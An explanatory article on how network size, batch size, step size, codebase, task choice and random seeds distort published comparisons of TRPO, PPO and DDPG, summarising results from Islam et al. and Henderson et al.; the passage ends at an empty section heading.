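# How hyper-parameter choices distort comparisons between deep reinforcement-learning algorithms such as TRPO and PPO

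## What TRPO and PPO do, and what the experimenter has to choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Researchers usually compare algorithms by running each on the same simulated tasks and ranking the scores. But every algorithm needs hyper-parameters, which are values the experimenter fixes before training, such as the size of the network or the length of a learning step. The scores depend heavily on these values, so one algorithm may outscore another only because it had better settings.

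Much of the evidence on this problem concerns two closely related algorithms, TRPO and PPO. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and meant it to be as reliable as TRPO and much simpler to implement.

### Policies, returns and advantages

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment*, in most of these experiments, is a physics simulator with a robot in it. At each time step $t$ the agent reads the state $s_t$ (the positions and velocities of the robot's joints), applies an action $a_t$ (a torque at each joint) and receives a reward $r_t$, which is larger when, for example, the robot moves forward faster. The *policy* $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. On the robot tasks, a neural network with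 weights $\theta$ maps the state to the mean of a bell curve for each torque, and the agent draws its action from these curves. An *episode* runs from a starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode.

Actions often affect rewards much later. A robot that leans too far forward may collect good rewards for another twenty steps before it falls. To deal with this delay, the usual implementations use a *value function* $V(s)$, the expected sum of future rewards from state $s$ under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ first. The *advantage* $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The true $V$ is unknown, so a second neural network learns to predict it from observed rewards, and the algorithm uses estimated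 advantages, $\hat A_t$.

TRPO and PPO are both *policy gradient* methods. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the weights to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less. After a large change to the policy, the agent visits different states, where estimates from the old batch are of little use. An update that looked like an improvement can therefore ruin the policy, which then collects the next batch. Both algorithms try to keep each update small enough for the estimates to stay useful, but they do so in different ways.

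### The TRPO update

Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be a ratio: the probability that the new policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to the action taken at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, gave it. TRPO chooses new weights by (approximately) solving

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)\big]\le\delta ,$$

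where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over the batch. The quantity to maximise is the *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the true return. It has the same slope as the true return at the old policy and becomes a worse guide as the new policy moves away. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The limit $\delta$ is thus a cap on how far the policy may move, averaged over the states in the batch.

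If a policy draws a single torque from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $d$ gives a KL divergence of $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\delta=0.01$, the value that Schulman and colleagues used throughout their TRPO experiments, the mean torque can move by about $0.14\sigma$ in a typical state.

The theory behind TRPO is stricter. It guarantees that the new policy's true return is at least the surrogate minus a penalty of $C$ times the largest KL divergence at any state. Here $C=4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, and an algorithm that used this penalty would barely change the policy at each update. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit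 on the average divergence, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. They could test a limit on the largest divergence only on cart-pole, a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower.

The algorithm solves the problem in four steps. First, it replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation, whose slope is the gradient $g$, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, whose curvature is a matrix $F$ (the Fisher information matrix). Second, it finds the direction $x$ that satisfies $Fx=g$. Schulman and colleagues' Hopper policy had 4,806 weights, so $F$ would have about 23 million entries. The conjugate gradient method needs only products of $F$ with a vector, so the matrix never has to be written down, and ten rounds of the method were enough. Third, the algorithm scales the step to the length $\sqrt{2\delta/x^{\mathsf T}Fx}$, which would reach the KL limit exactly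 if the approximations were exact. Because they are not, the fourth step is a line search, which shortens the step until the real surrogate improves and the real KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues reported that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same sequence.

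The older natural gradient method moves in the same direction as TRPO but uses a fixed multiplier instead of a hard limit. Schulman and colleagues tried multipliers spaced by factors of three and kept the best, but the method still failed to find a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, while TRPO found both. This is decent evidence that the limit helps, though each learning curve averages only five runs.

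### The PPO objective

PPO drops the constraint and the matrix and changes the objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 under the old policy and turned out to have a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the action contributes no gradient. If the advantage were negative, the objective would be flat below 0.24. If earlier gradient steps have pushed the probability of an action with a positive advantage below 0.24, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises that probability.

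Clipping therefore removes the reward for a large change in the policy but does not prevent one. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, meaning a region that the update may not leave. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is because all ratios equal one at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and its length depends on the optimizer. PPO needs less computation than TRPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's second-order computation.

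Clipping clearly improved the scores in the PPO experiments of Schulman and colleagues. They trained on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the random draws of a run, including the initial weights) and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The surrogate objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than random. With clipping, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for $\epsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Changing $\epsilon$ therefore moved the average by up to 0.12, which is more than the 0.08 between the best clipped version and the best version with a KL penalty instead, which scored 0.74.

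### The settings, and how each one acts

**Network size** sets how complicated a policy the network can represent. Two common choices are hidden layers of 64 and 64 units, with 4,096 weights between the layers, and hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, with 120,000. Size also affects how far PPO's policy moves in each update. PPO's learning rate limits how far the weights move, but the same learning rate can move the policy much further in a larger network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured a KL divergence per update 33.52 times higher with the 400-and-300 network than with the 64-and-64 one. TRPO caps the KL divergence directly, so its update cannot grow in this way. Enlarging both algorithms' networks by the same amount therefore in effect raises the step size of PPO alone.

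**Batch size** is the number of environment steps the agent collects before each update. Experimenters usually fix the total number of steps, so a larger batch means fewer updates. One million steps give about 488 updates at a batch of 2,048, and 40 at a batch of 25,000. Each update with the larger batch uses a better estimate of the direction to move in. If the steps were independent samples, the noise in the estimate would be about 3.5 times smaller (the square root of 25,000/2,048). But steps within an episode resemble each other, so the number of episodes may be a better guide to the noise. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,048 holds about two episodes and a batch of 25,000 holds 25.

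Large batches are especially useful for TRPO because it makes one carefully computed update per batch and uses the batch to estimate the curvature $F$ as well as the gradient. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, offer the intuition, which they did not test, that with small batches the gradient may differ so much between updates that training becomes unstable. In early TRPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues collected a million timesteps per update on their Hopper task, as many as in a whole training run in the later PPO experiments.

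**Step size** means a different quantity in each algorithm. In TRPO it is the KL limit $\delta$, which Islam and colleagues call "effectively the learning rate of TRPO". The step length is proportional to the square root of $\delta$, so a limit four times as large gives a step about twice as long. In PPO it is the learning rate of Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, though the clipping threshold $\epsilon$ also affects how far the policy moves. A $\delta$ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0003 are therefore not on a common scale, and an experimenter can't make the comparison fair by giving both algorithms the same step size. The best value also depends on the task and the other settings. The usual default for $\delta$ is 0.01, but Engstrom and colleagues chose 0.04 for the Walker2d task and 0.13 for Hopper after a grid search, which tries every combination of the listed values.

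**The discount factor** $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $l$ steps later by $\gamma^l$. The effective horizon, roughly the distance at which rewards stop counting, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 100 steps for 0.99 and 200 for 0.995. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight under 0.99 and 8% under 0.995. A longer horizon lets the agent learn from more distant consequences but adds noise, because the estimate includes events over more steps. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats $\gamma$ purely as a way to reduce this noise. The agent's final score is the undiscounted return, so training with $\gamma$ below one always optimizes a slightly wrong objective. The paper's two-legged robot did best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995, a horizon of one to two seconds at a hundredth of a second per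 step.

**The advantage parameter** $\lambda$ comes from the same paper. Its starting point is the one-step error

$$e_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If the value network predicted 10 for the current state, the agent then received a reward of 1, and the network predicts 10 for the next state, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the error is $1+9.9-10=0.9$: things went 0.9 better than expected. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

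$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,e_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ only the first error remains. This estimate has little noise but is biased wherever the value network is wrong, and early in training it is wrong everywhere. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to the discounted rewards received minus $V(s_t)$. The value network's mistakes then don't bias the gradient, but the estimate includes the noise of every later step. Values in between trade bias against noise, and errors more than roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead contribute little. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$ that is about 17 steps, compared with 100 at $\lambda=1$. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and found $\lambda=0$ too biased to work well.

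**Minibatches and epochs** determine how many gradient steps PPO takes on each batch. PPO splits the batch into minibatches, takes one gradient step on each, and repeats this pass for several epochs. In the standard setting, a batch of 2,048 environment steps makes 32 minibatches of 64, and ten epochs make 320 gradient steps. A million environment steps then produce about 156,000 gradient steps on the policy, whereas TRPO with a batch of 25,000 takes 40. More epochs extract more learning from the same experience, but by the last of them the policy has moved away from the one that collected the data. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, say that experimenters need to tune the learning rate and the minibatch size together, and warn that changing one while holding the other fixed may give misleading results.

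A complete choice of values for all of these is a *configuration*. The table gives four that researchers have used on simulated robots.

| Setting | TRPO, Henderson and colleagues | PPO, Henderson and colleagues | PPO, Schulman and colleagues | TRPO on Hopper, Schulman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 64, 64 | 64, 64 | 64, 64 | 50 units per layer |
| Batch size | 5,000 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,000,000 |
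| Step size | $\delta$ = 0.01 | learning rate 0.0003 | learning rate 0.0003 | $\delta$ = 0.01 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | none (sums the rewards received) |
| Epochs, minibatch | one policy step per batch | 10, 64 | 10, 64 | one policy step per batch |

Two columns carry the name TRPO, and their batch sizes differ by a factor of 200.

### The tasks and the usual report

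Most of the comparisons use a few simulated robots that run in the MuJoCo physics engine and are included in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. Three of them move in only two dimensions. Hopper is a single leg with three motorised joints, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a runner, each have two legs and six motorised joints. Humanoid is a full body in three dimensions and much the hardest of the four. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents a suite of 31 tasks that includes versions of these. In all its locomotion tasks, the goal is to move forward as quickly as possible, with penalties for excessive effort and for falling. Because of these penalties, a robot that cannot yet take a few steps without falling may do best early in training by standing still or diving slowly forward, and an algorithm that explores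 too little stays with that behaviour.

Raw scores are on different scales for different tasks. Hopper gives a bonus of 1 for every step on which the robot has not fallen, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that has learned only to stand scores around 1,000. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early after a fall, and scores can go well below zero. Averages across tasks therefore depend on how the experimenter rescales the scores.

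Researchers usually report a learning curve, which plots the mean return over a few runs against the number of environment steps. The runs differ only in their random seed. The TRPO curves average five runs and the PPO curves three. Researchers then reduce the curve to a number in different ways. Duan and colleagues averaged the return over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, while the PPO experiments on robots used the last 100 episodes. This choice can change which algorithm wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

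Once the measure is fixed, a run's score depends on the algorithm, the task, the configuration and the seed. Even the algorithm is less clearly defined than it sounds, since Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's gain over TRPO came from code-level details such as reward scaling. Comparisons routinely name the algorithm and the task, but a fair one must also say where each configuration came from, how many configurations the experimenter tried for each algorithm and on which tasks, how many seeds each algorithm ran with, and whether the report includes all of them.

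Duan and colleagues described their tuning in unusual detail. For most of their algorithms they ran a grid search on two tasks in each category, with five seeds per configuration, and kept the configuration with the highest mean return minus its standard deviation. On the remaining tasks they tried both winning configurations and reported the better result. For DDPG they used the published settings instead, so the tuning was uneven, but they disclosed this. The PPO paper lists PPO's settings in full and describes its rivals on the robot tasks as "tuned implementations", without giving their settings or the number of configurations tried.

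## One setting changed at a time: Islam et al. 2017 and Henderson et al. 2018

Two papers from McGill University measured how much these choices matter. Islam and colleagues studied TRPO and DDPG. Henderson and colleagues, who included both of the earlier paper's lead authors, added PPO and ACKTR. DDPG stores old experience and reuses it to train a network that predicts $Q(s,a)$, and moves the policy towards actions with higher predictions. ACKTR resembles TRPO but approximates the curvature matrix $F$ with less computation.

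Both groups changed one hyper-parameter at a time, kept the others at their default values, and trained five runs with different seeds for each setting. Henderson and colleagues trained for 2 million environment steps, mostly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and mostly with the code in OpenAI Baselines, a public library of implementations. They scored each run by its average return over the last 100 episodes and reported the mean of the five runs with its standard error, which estimates how much that mean would vary if they repeated all five. Islam and colleagues used the same two tasks but trained for 5,000 policy updates instead of a fixed number of steps.

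### The policy network

Henderson and colleagues' default policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, with the tanh function, which squashes each unit's output to between −1 and 1. They also tried two other sizes common in published work. In place of tanh, they tried ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them. These are the returns on HalfCheetah.

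| Policy network | TRPO, original code | TRPO, Baselines code | PPO, Baselines code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64, tanh (default) | 1,939 ± 140 | 205 ± 256 | 2,201 ± 323 |
| 400, 300, tanh | 1,791 ± 224 | −155 ± 188 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| 100, 50, 25, tanh | 2,151 ± 27 | 306 ± 261 | 1,314 ± 340 |
| 64, 64, ReLU | 3,041 ± 161 | 1,045 ± 114 | 2,971 ± 364 |
| 64, 64, leaky ReLU | not run | 778 ± 177 | 2,895 ± 365 |

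With the default network, PPO beats the original TRPO code by 262 points, which is close to a tie because the standard error of the difference is about 350. TRPO wins by almost 3,000 points, or six standard errors, with the 400-and-300 network, and by 837 with the three-layer network. With ReLU units the two are level again, at much higher scores. PPO beats the Baselines version of TRPO in every row except the one with the 400-and-300 network, usually by 1,000 points or more.

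Reporting any one of these rows would have seemed normal, since all the network sizes were in use at the time. A paper promoting PPO could have shown PPO scoring 2,971 and TRPO 1,045, and a paper promoting TRPO could have shown TRPO scoring 1,791 and PPO −1,180. If each algorithm gets its best row and TRPO gets its better codebase, TRPO scores 3,041 and PPO 2,971, a difference too small to favor either.

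PPO's collapse with the large network has a fairly clear cause, the 33-fold rise in the KL divergence of its updates. For small policy changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so each update moved the policy nearly six times as far. If that distance is roughly proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate from 0.0003 to about 0.00005 might have prevented the collapse. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a large network may need a different learning rate or clipping threshold, but their design excluded that run because it changes both the network size and the learning rate.

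The row is a reasonable test of what happens when someone swaps in a larger network and changes nothing else, and TRPO's explicit limit on the KL divergence is a real advantage in that case. It is unfair to PPO as a test of what PPO can do with a large network, because the step size was wrong. The paper's tables include no PPO run with a large network and a suitable step size, so they can't be used to separate the two readings.

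On Hopper, the same change lowered PPO's score from 2,790 to 61, far below the roughly 1,000 that a robot gets for standing still. TRPO's score changed little, from 2,674 to 2,980 in the original code. The size of the value network mattered less for PPO. With a value network of 400 and 300 units and the default policy network, PPO still scored 1,523 on HalfCheetah and 2,704 on Hopper. But the large value network cut ACKTR's Hopper score from 1,930 to 152. ReLU units in PPO's policy network raised its HalfCheetah score by 770 points, while ReLU units in its value network lowered it by 913, so a recommendation to use ReLU would have suited only the policy network.

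### Three programs called TRPO

The two TRPO columns in the table come from different implementations. Henderson and colleagues also ran a third, from rllab, the library Duan and colleagues released with their benchmark. With the default network, the three implementations scored as follows.

| Code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
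| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The HalfCheetah scores differ by a factor of nine, and the implementation that scores lowest there scores highest on Hopper. DDPG's HalfCheetah scores also varied by implementation. The Baselines version scored 4,198, the rllab version 1,573, and a later extension of rllab 2,771.

The programs in the table differed in their settings as well as their code. They used different optimizers for the value function, and rllab's TRPO had a linear value function, the only kind its TensorFlow version offered. For the learning curves comparing the three programs, Henderson and colleagues also used a batch of 20,000 steps for rllab and the original code but 5,000 for Baselines. Some of the gap therefore comes from ordinary settings, and the rest probably from code-level details. The Hopper scores for rllab's 400-and-300 and three-layer networks are also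 identical down to the standard error (1,243 ± 55), which looks like a copying error.

The problem persisted as the libraries matured. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran PPO from five popular libraries on 56 Atari games. Three of the five reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Those three still differed significantly from one another on nine games. Hundal and colleagues also repeated a published experiment with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the three outcomes they checked reversed. They found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that had treated implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. Their evidence is stronger than that of the 2017 comparison because it covers far more tasks.

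### The choice of task

Henderson and colleagues also held the settings and the code fixed and changed only the task. This table gives mean returns from the Baselines code, with 95% intervals for TRPO and PPO computed by resampling the five runs. Swimmer is a chain of links that must propel itself through a fluid.

| Task | TRPO | PPO | ACKTR | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,255 (1,000 to 1,465) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,166) | 3,889 | 5,037 |
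| Hopper | 2,965 (2,855 to 3,076) | 2,716 (2,589 to 2,848) | 2,547 | 1,632 |
| Walker2d | 3,073 (2,958 to 3,183) | 2,927 (2,515 to 3,361) | 2,285 | 1,582 |
| Swimmer | 215 (142 to 288) | 108 (101 to 119) | 50 | 32 |

DDPG is the best of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the worst on the other three tasks. PPO beats TRPO on HalfCheetah but loses to it on Hopper and Swimmer. PPO's lead of 1,800 on HalfCheetah is less statistically significant (p = 0.067) than TRPO's lead of 250 on Hopper (p = 0.033), because the Hopper runs vary much less.

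Henderson et al. attribute DDPG's pattern to the robots' dynamics. HalfCheetah is stable, so the random noise that DDPG adds to its actions does little harm. On Hopper the same noise often makes the robot fall, and DDPG tends to learn to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. On Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails gets a return of about 130 without swimming properly, so the learning curve can rise even though the robot has not learned the task.

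The paper describes these as results for the default settings, but on HalfCheetah the Baselines TRPO scores 1,255 here and 205 in the network experiments, and PPO scores 3,043 here and 2,201 there. All four of the TRPO and PPO scores on HalfCheetah and Hopper are closer to the ReLU row of the network experiments than to the tanh row, so these runs probably used ReLU policy networks. If so, one unrecorded setting accounts for the sixfold difference between the two TRPO scores on HalfCheetah.

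### λ, the KL limit and damping in TRPO

Islam and colleagues tested the settings in TRPO's own update. They compared their default advantage parameter, $\lambda = 1.0$, with 0.97. The lower value did better late in training on HalfCheetah and slightly better on Hopper, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.17 over the last 500 updates. With five runs per setting, this is only weak support for the advice to keep $\lambda$ a little below one.

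The default KL limit $\delta$ of 0.01 generally worked best. The only clear difference was on HalfCheetah, where 0.001 did worse (p = 0.04). On Hopper, the largest difference from the default, at a limit of 0.1, could easily have been chance (p = 0.29). A tenfold larger limit makes each step about three times as long, so TRPO on Hopper tolerates quite large errors in the KL limit. That fits with Engstrom and colleagues' later choice of 0.13 for the same task.

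They also varied the damping, a small multiple of the identity matrix that the algorithm adds to $F$ to keep the conjugate gradient calculation stable. Values from 0.00001 to 0.1 made no significant difference. Some of their p-values are averages of t-tests taken along the learning curves, a nonstandard procedure, so they are a rough guide at best. Even so, within the ranges tried, the settings specific to TRPO's update mattered much less than the network or the codebase.

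### Which batch size is best for TRPO?

The two papers seem to contradict each other on batch size. Islam and colleagues tried batches of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 steps and found 25,000 best. Henderson and colleagues found 1,024 best in both the original and the Baselines code and on both tasks, and scores fell steadily as the batch grew.

The papers measured the length of training in different units. Islam and colleagues gave every batch size the same number of updates, so larger batches also trained on more experience. Henderson and colleagues followed the usual practice of giving every batch size the same number of environment steps.

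| Batch size | Environment steps in 5,000 updates | Updates in 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 million | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 400 |
| 25,000 | 125 million | 80 |

In the first design, the agent with the largest batch collects 25 times as much experience as the agent with the smallest. Islam and colleagues note this and call the result intuitive for that reason. In the second design, TRPO updates its policy only 80 times with the largest batch. The blog post *speeding up trpo through parallelization and parameter adaptation* reports both effects on a single task. With 1,000 steps per update, learning looked noisy and poor when plotted against the number of updates, but was faster when plotted against the number of steps.

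The choice of unit does not explain everything. On HalfCheetah, Islam and colleagues' small-batch curves were already flattening at a lower level, which suggests that more updates would not have closed the whole gap. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million steps with five seeds, and larger batches gave higher final scores from the same amount of experience. Collecting the extra data by running more copies of the game at once helped more than running each copy for longer. The PPO runs were 50 times as long as Henderson and colleagues' runs and used a different algorithm on different tasks, so the two results are compatible. A small batch is probably the better choice for TRPO when experience is scarce, but its advantage may shrink or reverse in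 long runs.

Henderson and colleagues used a default batch of 5,000 for TRPO. By their own measurements this was not the best value at 2 million steps, so TRPO's scores under the default settings are probably too low in the comparison with PPO. The paper is also inconsistent, since it describes the batch of 20,000 in the codebase comparison as the result of optimization. The choice of batch size for TRPO can also make a new method look better, as with Q-Prop, an algorithm that combines TRPO-style updates with a DDPG-style $Q$ network. *Q-Prop* (2016) states that TRPO typically needs about 25,000 steps per update to perform well, and presents learning from a single episode per update as an advantage of the new algorithm.

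### Reward scaling in DDPG

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it changes the numbers that DDPG's $Q$ network has to learn. An agent that earns 5 points per step on HalfCheetah has a $Q$ value of about 1,000 early in an episode when $\gamma$ is 0.995. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 reduces that value to about 100. Neural networks learn badly from targets that are very large or very small, so the multiplier works as a hyper-parameter.

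The usual advice in 2017 was to multiply rewards by 0.1. Duan and colleagues had done so on every task and wrote that it seemed to make DDPG more stable. In *Q-Prop*, DDPG with this multiplier beat all the other algorithms on HalfCheetah. Islam and colleagues started from the Q-Prop code for DDPG but got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with unscaled rewards than with a multiplier of 0.1.

Henderson and colleagues tried a wider range of multipliers in the Baselines code. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01, and multipliers of 1 and 10 often worked well across the two tasks. Results differed between tasks, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, changed the effect of the multiplier. This may explain the disagreement with the earlier advice, because the best multiplier depends on how the rest of the network handles large numbers.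 For example, the policy network in Q-Prop's DDPG used tanh units, while Islam and colleagues' used ReLU units. None of these papers tested both unit types with several multipliers in the same code, which would settle the question.

A researcher who follows the published advice and copies the multiplier of 0.1 from an earlier paper may therefore weaken a DDPG baseline considerably. Henderson and colleagues recommend retuning the multiplier whenever DDPG is used as a baseline.

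### What earlier papers had used and reported

Both groups collected the settings and scores that earlier papers reported for their baselines. The table shows some of these beside the two groups' own results for TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah. Plappert and colleagues' 2017 paper tested adding noise to the network weights as a way to explore, and Henderson and colleagues give only approximate scores for that paper.

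| Paper | TRPO policy network | TRPO batch | DDPG reward multiplier | TRPO return | DDPG return | What the return measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 100, 50, 25 | 25,000 | 0.1 | 1,914 | 2,149 | mean over all of training |
| *Q-Prop* | 100, 50, 25 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 4,734 | 7,490 | best average within 30,000 episodes |
| Plappert and colleagues | 64, 64 | 5,000 | not listed | about 3,900 | about 1,800 | average return, 1 million steps |
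| Islam and colleagues | 400, 300 | 25,000 | 1 | 3,576 | 2,707 | average return, 500 updates |
| Henderson and colleagues | 64, 64 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,255 | 5,037 | mean of five runs, 2 million steps |

TRPO's score on this task ranges from 1,255 to 4,734, and DDPG's from about 1,800 to 7,490. DDPG scores higher in three of the papers and TRPO in two. A later author could make either algorithm look like the stronger baseline by choosing which paper to cite.

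The measures account for part of the spread. An average over all of training includes the early episodes, when the robot can barely move, while a maximum reflects the luckiest point on a noisy curve. After 500 updates on Hopper, Islam and colleagues' TRPO had an average return of 2,021 and a maximum average return of 3,229, 60% higher for the same runs. They argue that papers should report averages and standard deviations and avoid maxima, which seems right.

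The survey has mistakes. Henderson and colleagues list 5,197 as the maximum for 500 updates of TRPO on HalfCheetah, but in Islam and colleagues' table that figure is for 5,000 updates, and the maximum after 500 is 3,981. They also list a three-layer value network for Duan and colleagues' TRPO, but Duan and colleagues used a linear function. Neither mistake changes the overall picture, but they show how easily errors arise when one paper copies baseline details from another.

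### What changing one setting at a time misses

Henderson and colleagues varied the size and activation function of both the policy network and the value network, with three options for each of these four settings. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes nine configurations, or 90 runs per algorithm with five seeds on two tasks. Testing every combination would take 81 configurations and 810 runs.

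Changing one setting at a time works well if the effects simply add up, so that a larger network changes the score by the same amount whatever the learning rate is. Otherwise, the experiment measures a setting's effect only near the chosen defaults. Islam et al. and Henderson et al. both ran sound experiments on network size for TRPO on HalfCheetah, but their results depended on what they held fixed. With ReLU units and long training, Islam et al. found the 400-and-300 network clearly the best of the three sizes. With tanh units and 2 million steps, Henderson et al. found it the worst of the three in all three codebases.

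Later studies disagree about how common such interactions are. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports grid searches on algorithms that learn $Q$ values, a different family from TRPO and PPO. The best learning rate fell as the network grew (correlation −0.75) and rose with batch size (0.42). PPO's collapse would suggest the same direction, though keeping the default learning rate reduced performance only slightly in those experiments. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) maps PPO's performance on LunarLander, a simple landing task. Which reward-term weights led to successful training depended on the other hyper-parameters, sometimes with sharp boundaries.

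By contrast, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, swept 11 of PPO's settings and found "almost no complex interaction patterns" on Pendulum and Acrobot. One or two settings accounted for most of the variation on each task, though these differed between tasks. This gives some support to tuning one setting at a time, but both tasks are small swing-up problems. The study also left out network architecture, so it does not cover the interaction between network size and step size, which hurt performance most in Henderson and colleagues' tables.

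*SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for computer security, uses the same design. It starts from a popular library's default PPO settings, changes the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping one at a time, and trains twenty agents for each version. Performance after 2.5 million steps differed greatly between versions. The agents with the altered learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped, so the ranking might have been different after a longer run.

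Defaults cause a further problem because they were chosen for a particular algorithm, often on the same tasks used in the comparison. Henderson and colleagues' main settings for TRPO match the run scripts for the original TRPO code. Their PPO runs kept the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs that Schulman and colleagues had published for PPO, but used TRPO's $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. This gave PPO's advantage estimates an effective horizon of about 29 steps instead of 17. It is unclear whether the change helped or hurt PPO, since the paper has no run with PPO's original $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

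Even a single algorithm's default settings depend on the library. Stable Baselines, which grew out of the Baselines code, gives TRPO a batch of 1,024 steps, $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\lambda$ of 0.98. Two researchers who report "TRPO with default settings" may use batch sizes that differ by a factor of five.

Henderson and colleagues recommend searching for settings until each baseline at least matches the performance in its original paper. This would catch the worst cases, such as a PPO baseline that scores 61 on Hopper. But the original score may be unreliable, and a baseline that matches it may still have had far less tuning than the new algorithm.

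## Why a few random seeds mislead

Even with the code, the task and every hyper-parameter fixed, a run's score depends on its random seed. Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the individual results, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference. Henderson and colleagues presented the same experiment, with the same t and p, as evidence that averages over five seeds can mislead.

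### How far to trust the p-value

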